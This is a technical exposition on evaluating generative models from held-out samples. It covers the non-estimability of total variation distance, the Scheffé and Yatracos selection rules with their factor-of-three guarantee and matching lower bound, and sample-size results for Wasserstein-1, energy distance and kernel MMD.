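Suppose a candidate model gives the same probability to each of N outputs, where N is a trillion. The true distribution is either identical to the candidate, at total variation distance 0, or uniform on a hidden half of the outputs, chosen at random. In the second case, each output in the hidden half has probability 2/N instead of 1/N, and every other output has probability 0. Every output's probability therefore differs from the candidate's by 1/N, so the total variation distance is 1/2 × N × 1/N = 1/2.

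The evaluator knows the candidate exactly and has 10,000 draws from the truth, which covers either all N = one trillion outputs or a random half of them. A single draw can't distinguish the two cases, because the half is random, so each output is equally likely to come up in either case. A whole sample without repeats can't either, since every sequence of 10,000 different outputs is then equally likely in both cases. Only a repeat can help, because repeats are twice as common when the truth covers half as many outputs. But the chance of any repeat in 10,000 draws is about 0.005% if the truth covers all N outputs and 0.01% if it covers half of them.

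So in about 99.99% of samples the evaluator has no evidence about which case holds, and any score behaves the same way in both. No number is within 0.24 of both 0 and 0.5, so the score is off by more than 0.24 about half the time in at least one of the cases. For a larger sample we can choose a larger N and repeat the argument, so no sample size works for every true distribution, and TV is not estimable.

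The score from the last section, the distance between the model and the sample, fails here. The sample puts all its probability on 10,000 outputs, and the model gives those outputs a total probability of one in a hundred million, so the score is 0.99999999 whether or not the model is perfect.

The evaluator could tell the two cases apart with ten million draws, which would contain about 50 matching pairs if the truth is uniform on all N outputs and about 100 if it is uniform on half. In general, distinguishing a uniform truth from one that is clearly not uniform takes on the order of √N draws. Measuring the distance takes far more. *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no method can measure it with a sample that grows more slowly than N/log N. For a trillion outputs, that is about 36 billion draws, up to a constant factor.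 For passages of text, N is so large that even √N draws are infeasible.

### Ranking two models with one test

An evaluator who can't measure two models' total variation (TV) distances from the true distribution can still choose between the models. Yannis Yatracos proved in 1985 that a modest sample is enough to choose a model whose TV is at most three times the other's, plus a small error. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, call this result remarkable because it holds even when the set of possible outputs is infinite.

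The method uses one test, which the evaluator works out from the two candidates before looking at the sample. Let S be the set of outputs to which model 1 gives a higher probability than model 2 does. Statisticians call this the Scheffé set of the pair, and the method the Scheffé test. No other test separates the two models better, because S collects exactly the outputs on which model 1 has the larger probability, so

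q₁(S) − q₂(S) = TV(q₁, q₂).

The evaluator computes the share of held-out items that fall in S and picks the model whose probability of S is closer to that share.

With language models, the evaluator does this by checking which model gives the higher probability to each held-out text, and to each text in a large batch from model 1 and another from model 2. Suppose that model 1 gives the higher probability to 80% of its own texts, 30% of model 2's texts and 60% of the held-out texts. The held-out share is 20 points from model 1's and 30 points from model 2's, so the evaluator picks model 1. Each text counts once, however large the difference between the two probabilities, so a single strange text can't dominate the result.

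The proof of the factor 3 needs only the triangle inequality. Let model 1 be the better one, at distance d from the truth, and suppose that the evaluator picks model 2 anyway. Let t be the error in the held-out share. Total variation limits the difference on every set of outputs, so q₁(S) is within d of the truth's probability of S and within d + t of the held-out share. The evaluator picked model 2, so q₂(S) is at least as near to that share and is also within d + t of it. The two models' probabilities of S are therefore at most 2d + 2t apart, and this gap is the total variation between them. Going from model 2 to the truth by way of model 1 gives

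TV(q₂, q*) ≤ TV(q₂, q₁) + TV(q₁, q*) ≤ (2d + 2t) + d = 3d + 2t.

An additive error of 0.05 requires t = 0.025. The evaluator estimates only one share from the held-out sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single test gives about 2,950 draws at 95% confidence. This number does not depend on how many outputs are possible, even if there are infinitely many.

The Scheffé test can pick the wrong model even with unlimited data. This example has four possible outputs, and S consists of outputs a and b.

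| | a | b | c | d | Probability of S | TV from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Model 2's probability of S differs from the true probability by 0.09 and model 1's by 0.10, so the evaluator picks model 2, even though it is 2.7 times as far from the truth. Model 2 is wrong about a, b, c and d, but in S its errors on a and b have opposite signs and partly cancel. The evaluator could avoid the mistake by counting how often each output occurs and computing both distances directly, which is possible with four outputs but not with a trillion.

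The guarantee also requires the sample to be independent of both models. Under an estimable IPM, one good sample can safely evaluate even models that were tuned on it, but under TV it can't. Suppose model 2 replays the 10,000 held-out texts. Those texts are then exactly the outputs to which model 2 gives higher probability than model 1 does. That set contains the whole held-out sample and all of model 2's probability, so model 2 matches the sample perfectly and wins, although its TV from the truth is close to 1. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the set depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

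### Comparing many models at once

A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, each with its own Scheffé set. For each model, Yatracos's rule finds the set on which the model's probability differs most from the share of held-out samples in that set, then picks the model whose largest difference is smallest. The proof is nearly the same as for two models and gives the same bound, 3d + 2t, where d is now the distance of the best of the hundred. The union bound over 4,950 sets raises the required sample size from 2,950 to about 9,760 for the same error and confidence.

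A knockout tournament, in which the winner of each pairwise comparison plays the next round, has a much worse guarantee. The best model can lose to one three times as far from the truth, which can then lose to one nine times as far. A hundred models need seven rounds, so the guaranteed factor would be 3⁷, or 2,187. Aamand and colleagues point out a related problem with randomized methods. Normally, someone whose method works two times out of three repeats it and keeps the best result. Here, choosing the best result is itself a ranking problem with a factor of 3, so the combined factor is 9.

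### Why no method can beat three

Bousquet and colleagues gave a construction in which no method achieves a factor below 3, so the factor is not a weakness of the Scheffé test. The numbers here follow Aiyer and colleagues' May 2026 restatement of that construction.

The proof divides the outputs into blocks of eleven and calls half of the blocks left and half right. Model 1 gives each output in the left blocks slightly less than the average probability and each output in the right blocks slightly more. Model 2 does the opposite. A truth of type 1 differs from model 1 only in one hidden output per block, chosen at random. The truth gives the hidden output about twice the average probability in a left block and zero probability in a right block. A truth of type 2 is related to model 2 in the same way. The table shows the probability of each output as a multiple of the average.

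| | Hidden output in a left block | Other ten in a left block | Hidden output in a right block | Other ten in a right block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Model 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Truth of type 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Truth of type 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.9 |

If the truth is of type 1, it exceeds model 1 only at the hidden output of each left block, by 1.1. A left and a right block together hold 22 units of probability, so its total variation distance from model 1 is 1.1/22 = 0.05. The truth exceeds model 2 by 0.9 at the hidden left output and by 0.2 at each of ten right outputs, a total of 2.9, so its distance from model 2 is 2.9/22 ≈ 0.132. If the truth is of type 2, the two distances are swapped.

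The evaluator has to work out which type the truth is, and the held-out sample gives almost no help. Every block has the same total probability under every truth, because 2 + 10 × 0.9 and 10 × 1.1 are both 11, so the evaluator learns nothing from which blocks the draws land in. Within a left block, the hidden output is more likely than the others under a type 1 truth, but the evaluator doesn't know which output is hidden. Averaged over the eleven possibilities, each output in the block has a chance of exactly one in eleven under either type, so a block that contributes one draw gives no evidence about the type.

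Only blocks that the sample hits more than once can provide evidence, and there are very few of these when the sample size is well below the square root of the number of blocks. With a trillion outputs there are about 91 billion blocks, and the chance that at least two of 10,000 draws share a block is about 0.05%. So whatever method the evaluator uses, for at least one possible truth it picks the farther model at least 49.9% of the time. Even two draws from the same block don't help, because they land on the same output one time in ten under both types. Evidence requires at least three draws from one block.

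A guarantee with factor 2.6 and additive error 0.001 would require the chosen model to be within 2.6 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.131 of the truth, and the wrong model is at 0.132. So that guarantee is impossible. The Scheffé test's guarantee of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 still holds because both models are within that distance. The Scheffé test is exactly undecided in this construction because the truth gives the right blocks a probability of 0.50, midway between model 1's 0.55 and model 2's 0.45.

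The construction also works with 0.1 replaced by any β for which (1 + β)/β is a whole number, and that number is the block size. The better model is at distance β/2 from the truth, and the other is (3 − β)/(1 + β) times as far away. With β = 0.01, the blocks have 101 outputs, the distances are 0.005 and 0.0148, and the ratio is 2.96. As β shrinks, the ratio approaches 3, so no factor below 3 works for every truth. However, the ratio is near 3 only when the better model is very close to the truth. When the better model is at distance 0.25, the other is at 0.42, a ratio of 1.67. For models that far from the truth, the construction does not rule out a guarantee with a factor below 3.

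The original 2019 proof contained a subtle error. Aamand and colleagues found and corrected it, and extended the proof to any number of candidate models. Bousquet and colleagues have since revised their manuscript. In the extended version, one of n models is near the truth and all the others are almost three times as far from it. If the set of outputs is large enough for the sample size, no method that must pick one of the models finds the near one with probability much above 1/n, the probability of finding it by guessing at random.

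### Averages and blends

Choosing at random does better on average. Let a be the difference between model 1's probability of S and the truth's, and let b be the same difference for model 2. Ignoring the small sampling error, the evaluator picks model 1 with probability b/(a + b) and model 2 with probability a/(a + b). If model 1 is the better one, at distance d, then model 2 is at most d + a + b from the truth. The average distance of the chosen model is therefore at most d + a, which is at most 2d because a is at most d. Mahalanabis and Štefankovič proved this bound for two models in 2008. Aamand and colleagues proved that the best possible factor for n models is 3 − 2/n, which is 2.8 for ten models and 2.98 for a hundred.

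This doesn't contradict the lower bound of 3, because weak evaluability requires the chosen model to be good with probability 1 − δ. In the block construction, choosing by coin toss gives an average distance of 0.091, but the evaluator picks the model at distance 0.132 half the time.

A developer who can build a new model instead of picking an existing one can get a factor of 2 with high probability. In the block construction, an equal blend of the two models gives every output the same probability, and this blend is 0.091 from the truth whichever type the truth is. In general, the developer looks for a distribution u that is at least as close to every candidate as the truth is, up to ε. If the best candidate is at distance d from the truth, then u is within d + ε of that candidate and, by the triangle inequality, within 2d + ε of the truth.

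Bousquet and colleagues proved that a factor of 2 is achievable for any finite set of candidates, and no method can guarantee a smaller one. Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar (2026), in *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection*, show that achieving it takes the same order of samples as Yatracos's rule. With many candidates, blending them is not enough to guarantee this factor, and the distribution their method produces may not be a blend. These results are useful for building a model, but an evaluator who must choose which of two existing models to release still faces the factor of 3.

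### Every bounded IPM is exact or has a factor of three

The proof for the Scheffé test also works for other IPMs. For any class of tests with values from 0 to 1, the evaluator finds the test whose averages under the two models differ most, or one as close to that maximum as desired. The evaluator then estimates this test's average from the held-out sample and picks the model whose average is nearer. The same algebra gives a factor of 3, and the same 2,950 draws are enough for an additive error of 0.05, however rich the class is.

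Every bounded IPM is 3-weakly evaluable, and some are estimable. In April 2026 Aiyer and colleagues proved that an IPM defined by yes/no tests is either estimable or has a best factor of exactly 3. The factor is 3 when the tests have infinite VC dimension. In a May paper they proved that no factor below 3 is possible for graded tests whose fat-shattering dimension is infinite at some gap. So no bounded IPM has a best factor of, say, 2 or 1.5.

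To prove that factors below 3 are impossible, we have to find the block construction inside an arbitrary IPM. Suppose that the dimension is finite at every gap above 0.2 and infinite at every gap below it. Then the class can shatter arbitrarily large sets of points at a gap of 0.199, so for any way of marking the points high or low, some test separates the high points from the low ones by at least 0.199. Using these points directly as the outputs in the block construction may not work, because 0.199 is only the minimum gap. A test may differ by 0.9 on some pairs of points, and then moving a little probability from one point to another could change the IPM far more than it should.

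The May proof avoids this by using a batch of points, instead of a single point, for each output in the construction. It draws many separate batches at random from one very large shattered set. To draw an "output", one picks a batch and then a random point in it. Because the batches come from the same set and the dimension is finite just above 0.2, the new uniform convergence theorem applies. If the batches are large enough, the extreme pairs of points average out, and no test's average differs by more than about 0.201 between any two batches.

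Suppose two distributions over batches have total variation v. Turning one into the other means moving a probability of v between batches, which changes any test's average by at most 0.201 × v. Some test is high on every batch that has more probability under the first distribution and low on every other batch, and its averages under the two distributions differ by at least 0.199 × v. The IPM between the distributions is therefore about 0.2 times their total variation, so any total variation problem can be restated almost exactly as an IPM problem with distances one fifth as large.

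In the block construction, the distance 0.05 becomes at most 0.0101 and the distance 0.132 becomes at least 0.0262, so the ratio is 2.61 instead of 2.64. A smaller β and gaps closer to 0.2 bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 3. The held-out sample helps no more than before, because a draw identifies a batch, and its position within the batch is random whatever the truth is.

This argument depends on the sharp version of uniform convergence. Bartlett and Long's older theorem, with its extra factor of 2, guarantees agreement between batches only to within about 0.4. The upper limit on the smaller distance would then be 0.02, while the lower limit on the larger one would still be 0.0262, for a ratio of 1.3. Even with β close to zero, the ratio would not exceed 1.5. The proof would rule out only factors below 1.5 and leave those from 1.5 to 3 undecided, so it would not establish the dichotomy.

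The theorem is about arbitrarily small errors, so it can look more serious than it is for a particular class. For example, the IPM over all tests with values between 0.50 and 0.51 is exactly one hundredth of the total variation, so its best factor is 3. But an evaluator who can tolerate an error of 0.01 needs no data, because this IPM is never larger than 0.01.

The dichotomy covers only IPMs, and the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, is not an IPM. Aiyer and colleagues note that the block construction rules out factors below about 1.12 for the Hellinger distance, and they leave open what the best possible factor is.

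### What a sample can certify

The factor-3 guarantee is empty once the better model's TV from the truth is 1/3 or more. A TV of 1/3 is smaller than it may sound, because the best possible detector is right with probability ½ + TV/2 on an even mix of real and generated texts, which is only two thirds in this case. If detectors can reach that accuracy for both models, the Scheffé test guarantees nothing about which model is closer to the truth.

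The evaluator can often tell from the same three counts that the guarantee is empty. Suppose that two models produce quite different texts, so that model 1 gives the higher probability to 99% of its own texts and to 1% of model 2's. Suppose it also gives the higher probability to 55% of the held-out texts. TV is at least as large as the difference on any one set, so model 1 is at least about 0.44 from the truth and model 2 at least about 0.54. With 2,950 held-out draws, the sampling error is at most 0.025 at 95% confidence, so both distances are above 1/3 at that confidence level. Model 1 wins the comparison, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is the closer model.

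An evaluator can use any test chosen before seeing the sample to certify a lower limit on TV. For example, if a detector flags 70% of a model's texts and 10% of 10,000 real ones, the model's TV from the truth is at least 0.588 with 95% confidence. A better detector may raise this limit, so a low limit doesn't mean that the model is good.

No sample of practical size gives a useful upper limit on TV. Suppose a model matches the truth perfectly and gives every text a tiny probability, as language models do with long texts. Now suppose instead that the real data are random picks from a fixed library of a trillion texts that the model once generated. The model gives the library almost no probability in total, so its TV from this truth is close to 1. But 10,000 draws from the library look exactly like 10,000 draws from the model, apart from a 0.005% chance of a repeat. A procedure whose upper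 limit is correct 95% of the time must report a limit close to 1 at least 95% of the time when the truth is such a library. Since the samples look the same, it must do so almost as often when the model is perfect.

As with the average length of texts, the evaluator gets a bound on one side only. Aamand and colleagues likewise point out that nobody can validate how good a chosen candidate is unless the sample size grows with the number of outputs. So the hospital cannot get a certificate in total variation for its synthetic records. It has to choose a smaller class of tests, such as the ones its own analyses will run, and accept a certificate that covers only those tests.

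### Between three and one

On a finite set of outputs, a large enough sample brings the factor down to 1. For two models and a trillion outputs, a factor of 3 with additive error 0.05 takes about 2,950 draws. The lower bound of Aamand and colleagues implies that guaranteeing a factor below 2.9, for arbitrarily small additive error, takes at least on the order of 200,000 draws. Measuring the distances takes something like 36 billion. The last two figures leave out constant factors.

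Nobody knows how the required sample size grows between these points. It might rise gradually, so that a few million draws could be enough for a factor of 2, or it might jump almost immediately to the billions needed for measuring the distance. The answer matters most for models with short structured outputs, such as diagnostic codes or database entries, where the number of possible outputs is large but manageable.

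## Proofs about Wasserstein-1 and kernel distances

Total variation (TV) ignores how far apart outputs are. Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a line segment in the plane, and the model is uniform on a parallel segment 0.01 away. The two have no outputs in common, so their TV is 1. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that TV stays at 1 however close the segments get. The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) between them is 0.01, the size of the gap. Because W1 takes the distance between outputs into account, we can measure it from a sample on some spaces where we can't measure TV. On other spaces W1 is as hard to measure as TV, or harder.

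### Two ways to compute W1

In the picture of W1 as the work of moving a pile of dirt, a transport plan specifies how much probability to carry from each output x to each output y, and its cost is the average distance carried. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1(q, q*) = the minimum, over transport plans, of the average of distance(x, y).

The same number is also an IPM:

The Wasserstein-1 distance W1(q, q*) is the largest absolute difference between the average of f under q and the average of f under q*, over all test functions f that satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ distance(x, y) for every x and y.

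Mathematicians call these tests 1-Lipschitz. Half of the equality is easy to prove. Any plan turns q into q*, so the difference between a test's two averages is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the plan. Each term is at most distance(x, y), so the difference is at most the plan's average distance. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the harder half in 1958, showing that the difference for the best test equals the average distance for the best plan.

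For example, suppose the outputs are numbers. The truth is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The model gives 0 with probability 0.5, 4 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3. One plan moves 0.1 of probability from 4 to 0 and 0.1 from 4 to 10, so its total probability times distance is 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 1. The test "distance from 4" averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8 under the truth and 3.8 under the model, a difference of 1. W1 is therefore at most 1 by the plan and at least 1 by the test, so it is exactly 1.

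### Bounded spaces of finite dimension

Aiyer and colleagues prove theorems about test classes in general, and what these theorems imply for W1 depends on which outputs are possible and how far apart they are. If the outputs lie in a bounded space of finite dimension, W1 is estimable. If infinitely many outputs all lie at distance 1 from one another, W1 equals TV. If outputs can be arbitrarily far apart, W1 is not even weakly evaluable.

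We first consider a bounded space, with units chosen so that no two outputs are more than 1 apart. The values of a Lipschitz test then differ by at most 1. Adding a constant to a test doesn't change the difference between its averages, so we can assume that its values lie between 0 and 1. According to the April theorem of Aiyer and colleagues, W1 is estimable if these tests have finite fat-shattering dimension at every gap γ.

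This dimension is the largest number of points that fit in the space with every pair at least γ apart. Suppose the tests shatter two points x and y at gap γ, with thresholds r and s. Some test is high at x and low at y, so its value at x exceeds its value at y by at least r − s + γ. Another test is low at x and high at y, so its value at y exceeds its value at x by at least s − r + γ. One of these two numbers is at least γ, and a Lipschitz test can change by γ only between points at least γ apart, so x and y are at least γ apart. Conversely, if the points in a set are all at least γ apart, then for every way of assigning them the values 0 and γ, some Lipschitz test on the whole space takes those values, so the tests shatter the set at gap γ.

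In a 10-dimensional unit cube, where the distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate, the count at γ = 0.2 is 6¹⁰, about 60 million. Letting each coordinate be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 gives that many points. No larger set works, because the cube splits into 6¹⁰ smaller cubes of side 1/6, and two points in the same small cube are less than 0.2 apart. At γ = 0.1 the dimension is 11¹⁰, about 26 billion. The dimension is finite at every gap, so W1 is estimable on this cube, but these numbers suggest that the sample will have to be enormous.

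### How the error depends on dimension

As with other IPMs, the score is the distance between the model and the held-out sample. Its error is at most W1(q̂, q*), the distance between the sample and the truth. We can estimate this distance by dividing a d-dimensional unit cube into about s^(−d) cells of side s. On average, the shares of n draws that land in M cells differ from the true shares by a total of at most √(M/n). Moving this excess between neighbouring cells adds about s times the amount moved to W1, or s · √(s^(−d)/n).

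In one dimension the largest cells contribute most to the total transport distance, which is of order 1/√n. In two dimensions every cell size contributes equally, which adds a factor of log n. Above two dimensions the smallest cells contribute most. We can stop shrinking them when there are as many cells as draws, at s = n^(−1/d), and the total is then of order n^(−1/d).

Richard Dudley proved in the 1960s that, above two dimensions, the average error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d) for any true distribution that has a density on a bounded region, as Weed and Bach recount in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017). *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives bounds that hold at every sample size, but without usable constants. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein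 distance* (Fournier, 2022) supplies them. For the unit cube with the same distance as above, the average error is at most 3.72 · n^(−1/3) in three dimensions and 2.09 · n^(−1/5) in five.

The next table converts his bounds into the number of draws that brings the average error down to 0.1. The last column comes from a simple lower bound, explained below, for a true distribution that is uniform on the cube.

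| Dimension | Enough draws for any true distribution | Fewest draws that could be enough for a uniform one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 3 |
| 2 | 5,300 | 12 |
| 3 | 51,000 | 53 |
| 4 | 360,000 | 256 |
| 5 | 4 million | 1,300 |
| 6 | 53 million | 6,200 |
| 8 | 13 billion | 150,000 |
| 10 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 million |

In three or more dimensions, halving the error multiplies the sample sizes in both columns by 2^d, which is 8 in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten. The columns are far apart in high dimensions because multiplying the constant in an error bound by c multiplies the sample size by c^d. In ten dimensions, Fournier's constant is only four times the one in the lower bound, but this makes the sample size about a million (4¹⁰) times larger.

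The lower bound follows from comparing volumes. In ten dimensions, the points within 0.15 of a given draw form a cube of side 0.3, with volume 0.3¹⁰. 10,000 such cubes cover at most 6% of the space, so at least 94% of the true probability is more than 0.15 away from every draw. Any transport plan from the sample to the true distribution must move that probability farther than 0.15. The same argument applies at other distances, and integrating over all of them shows that W1(q̂, q*) is at least 0.18. The bound would hold even if the 10,000 points were chosen to cover the cube as well as possible, and Weed and Bach find it surprising that random draws often do about as well.

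The same calculation applies to a model that only replays memorised outputs. If it has memorised 10,000 outputs and the truth is uniform on the cube, its W1 distance from the truth is at least 0.18. So W1 detects memorisation, unlike the length tests, and this is closely connected with the large number of samples it needs. If a modest sample is enough to measure an IPM with this score, that sample is already close to the truth under the IPM, and a model that replays the sample is equally close.

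These results bound the average error, but estimability requires a small error with high probability. The difference is minor here. Replacing one draw moves 1/n of the sample's probability by a distance of at most 1, so it changes W1(q̂, q*) by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that, with 10,000 draws, the error exceeds its average by more than about 0.012 at most 5% of the time.

A better score might need fewer draws, but the number needed would still grow rapidly with the dimension. The construction that rules out measuring TV also works on the grid of 6¹⁰ points, with a model that is uniform on the grid and a truth that is either the same or uniform on a random half. In the second case half the probability has to move at least 0.2, so W1 is at least 0.1. The draws can't distinguish the two cases unless they contain a repeat, which happens less than 2% of the time with 1,000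 draws. Any score based on them is therefore off by about 0.05 or more nearly half the time in one of the cases. In twenty dimensions the same argument shows that even a million draws are too few.

### When a blank image beats the truth

The error can also rank a bad model above a perfect one. Bottou and colleagues adapt an example in which the true distribution is uniform on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points on the sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 draws to a new point is still about 1.3 away, so a perfect model scores about 1.3. A model that always outputs the centre of the sphere, which might be an image of uniform grey, scores 1 because the centre is at distance 1 from every point on the sphere. Lower scores are better, so this model ranks above the perfect one until the number of draws is exponential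 in the dimension.

The factor-3 method for bounded IPMs needs only one test, chosen using the two models, and in this example it picks the perfect model from a single held-out draw. The Lipschitz test that best separates the two models is the distance from the centre, which averages 1 under the perfect model and 0 under the grey one. Every held-out draw has the value 1, which matches the perfect model's average.

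If no two outputs are more than 1 apart, 2,950 draws are enough for this method to reach an additive error of 0.05 in any number of dimensions, whereas measuring W1 to within 0.1 in ten dimensions may take trillions. The evaluator must find the best separating test, which can take a very large calculation when both models are complicated, but this uses no held-out data.

### Spaces where W1 is the same as TV

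Suppose there are infinitely many possible outputs and every two of them are at distance 1. An evaluator who counts two outputs only as "the same" or "different" uses this distance, perhaps without noticing. All probability that moves travels distance 1, so W1 is the smallest amount of probability that must be moved, which is TV. Equivalently, the Lipschitz tests are the functions whose values span at most 1. Up to an added constant, these are the functions that define TV. W1 is therefore not estimable here, and its best factor is 3.

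The distances don't have to be exactly equal. The dichotomy that Aiyer and colleagues proved in May shows that it is enough for the space to be bounded and to contain infinitely many outputs that are at least some fixed distance from each other. Texts of unlimited length meet both conditions when the distance is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other, capped at 100, because infinitely many texts are at least 100 edits apart.

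Finite sets of texts have the same problem in practice. For example, there are finitely many 100-token passages over a vocabulary of 50,000, so W1 is estimable on them. But if the distance between two passages is the share of positions where they differ, a standard counting argument from coding theory shows that more than 10²⁰⁰ passages are all at least 1/2 apart. For distributions on those passages, W1 is between half of TV and TV itself, so a low W1 is about as hard to certify as a low TV.

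### Spaces with no limit on distance

Suppose model A always outputs the same point, and model B does too, except that one output in a million lies a trillion units away. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving a millionth of the probability a trillion units, so the W1 distance between the models is a million. Even if B is the true distribution, 10,000 draws miss the distant point about 99% of the time. The distance from A's point is an unbounded Lipschitz test, so the argument about a single unbounded test carries over, and W1 is not weakly evaluable on any space with unbounded distances.

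An assumption about the true distribution can restore the guarantee. Fournier restates the 2013 theorem for distributions on an unbounded space of d dimensions. The rates stay the same if the average of some power of the distance from the centre is finite. Above two dimensions, any power greater than d/(d − 1) is enough. To calculate a sample size, the evaluator also needs an upper bound on that average. For example, suppose that in nine dimensions the average seventh power of the distance from the centre is at most R⁷. By Fournier's constants, the average error is then at most twice his bound for a cube of side 2R. If model B is the true distribution, R would have to be in the billions, and an evaluator who assumed R = 1 usually couldn't tell from the sample that the assumption was wrong.

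### Data with fewer dimensions than the space

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but most settings of those values look like noise. Real photographs may lie near a much smaller set, such as a curved surface of ten or twenty dimensions. The calculation with cells depended on the dimension only through the number of cells that the true distribution occupies. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the dimension of this smaller set, called the intrinsic dimension. If the true distribution is spread over a smooth 5-dimensional surface inside a 3,072-dimensional space, the error is of order n^(−1/5).

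Real data are unlikely to lie exactly on a surface, so Weed and Bach also prove bounds for data near one. If every output lies within ε of a set of dimension d, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) until the sample reaches about (3ε)^(−d) draws. With d = 5 and ε = 0.001, that is about 4 trillion draws. The bound multiplies the rate by 60 in this case, so even with that many draws it guarantees only that the error is at most 0.18. The theorem is more useful for predicting how the error shrinks than for choosing a sample size. In this example, halving the error takes 32 times as many draws.

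Their bound for clustered data has smaller constants. If the true distribution lies in m balls of radius Δ, the average error is at most 12 · √(m/n) for samples of up to m/(2Δ)² draws. For ten clusters of radius 0.01, the bound is 0.24 at 25,000 draws, even in a million dimensions. Most of the error comes from estimating each cluster's share of the distribution, which is as easy as estimating the probability of each face of a ten-sided die. Errors within a cluster add at most its diameter, 0.02.

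W1 is unchanged under these assumptions, so it still separates any two distributions. But a detail that moves each output by no more than ε adds no more than ε to W1. A model that reproduces the surface but leaves out the film grain of real photographs can have a W1 of 0.001, though a person could tell its pictures from real ones at once. The guarantee also depends on the true distribution having low dimension at scales that the sample doesn't resolve. For almost any pattern of slowing improvement, Weed and Bach construct a distribution whose error follows that pattern. An error that falls quickly over the first 10,000 draws may therefore fall much more slowly afterwards.

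Stronger assumptions allow a smaller error. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) assumes that the data lie on an unknown, gently curved closed surface of dimension d, with a density that is smooth to order β and stays above a fixed positive level. The best possible error in a distance equivalent to W1 is then of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and β = 2 the exponent is 3/14, so halving the error takes about 25 times as many draws instead of 1,024.

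His method achieves this rate by fitting a smooth surface and a smooth density to the sample. An evaluator can use the fitted distribution in place of the raw sample and apply the triangle inequality as before. In effect, the evaluator trains a second generative model on the held-out data and compares the candidate with it. The fit smooths over any real gaps and narrow spikes in the density, so a candidate that also smooths them over gets too good a score. The assumption about the minimum density rules out such gaps, but a collection of cat and dog photographs may well have a gap between the cats and the dogs.

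### Kernel distances

The evaluator can use fewer tests instead of assuming something about the true distribution. According to the rates Stéphanovitch cites, if the tests must be smooth to order d/2 or higher (at least five bounded derivatives in ten dimensions), the best possible error is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses very smooth tests and reaches this rate in every dimension.

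The proof is short. Take a kernel that gives every output a similarity of 1 to itself, and let κ be the average similarity between two independent draws from the truth. When the evaluator compares the sample with itself, each draw is paired with itself 1/n of the time, and such a pair has similarity 1 instead of κ on average. Everything else in the formula for MMD² cancels, which leaves

average of MMD²(q̂, q*) = (1 − κ)/n.

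With 10,000 draws, the average MMD between the sample and the true distribution is therefore at most 0.01. For a Gaussian kernel, the same argument about replacing one draw shows that the MMD is at most about 0.027 with 95% confidence. So MMD with a fixed Gaussian kernel can be estimated on any finite-dimensional space, bounded or not. In the example with the distant output, a millionth of the probability adds at most 0.0000014 to MMD, however far away the output is.

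Bottou and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for the energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses the distance between outputs directly:

energy distance² = 2 × average distance(x, y) − average distance(x, x′) − average distance(y, y′).

x and x′ are draws from the model, and y and y′ are draws from the truth. On the 1,000-dimensional sphere, the energy distance to the truth is about 0.012 for 10,000 draws from the perfect model and about 0.77 for the grey image, so the score now ranks the perfect model first. But because the energy distance uses plain distances, it has the same problem as W1 on an unbounded space.

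This efficiency comes with a loss of sensitivity. A model that has memorised a million points on the sphere and replays them at random has a W1 of about 1.3 from the true distribution. Its energy distance is about 0.0012, a tenth of the sampling error with 10,000 draws, so the energy distance can barely distinguish this model from a perfect one.

MMD is also tiny between a model that is uniform on a trillion outputs and a truth that is uniform on a random half of them. The TV is 0.5, but the MMD is typically a millionth or less for a Gaussian kernel of any width, and the evaluator would need about a trillion draws to distinguish it from 0. The theorem guarantees a small error in the metric, but the metric may be far smaller than that error even when the distributions differ in important ways.

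Fine detail also has little effect on W1 or the energy distance. Suppose the model's density differs from the truth by a ripple, too high in some places and too low in others nearby. If the ripple's wavelength halves, W1 roughly halves, because the excess has half as far to travel. In d dimensions, the squared energy distance weights a ripple of frequency t in proportion to 1/t^(d+1), according to a formula that Bottou and colleagues cite. In ten dimensions, halving the wavelength divides the energy distance by about 45. With a very wide Gaussian kernel, MMD depends almost entirely on the difference between the two distributions' averages, so a model that always outputs the average image would be close to the truth by this measure.

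Bottou and colleagues report that image generators trained to minimise MMD usually make worse-looking pictures than generators trained on an approximation to W1. The exceptions they discuss convert each image into a short list of features and apply the kernel to those features. This can make MMD sensitive again to the differences that matter, provided the features preserve them.

### Neural networks as tests

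The approximation to W1 used to train image generators is also an IPM, whose test functions are neural networks of a fixed architecture. Bottou and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Arora and colleagues that the error for such a class is of order √(log n / n) in any dimension, though the constant may be large.

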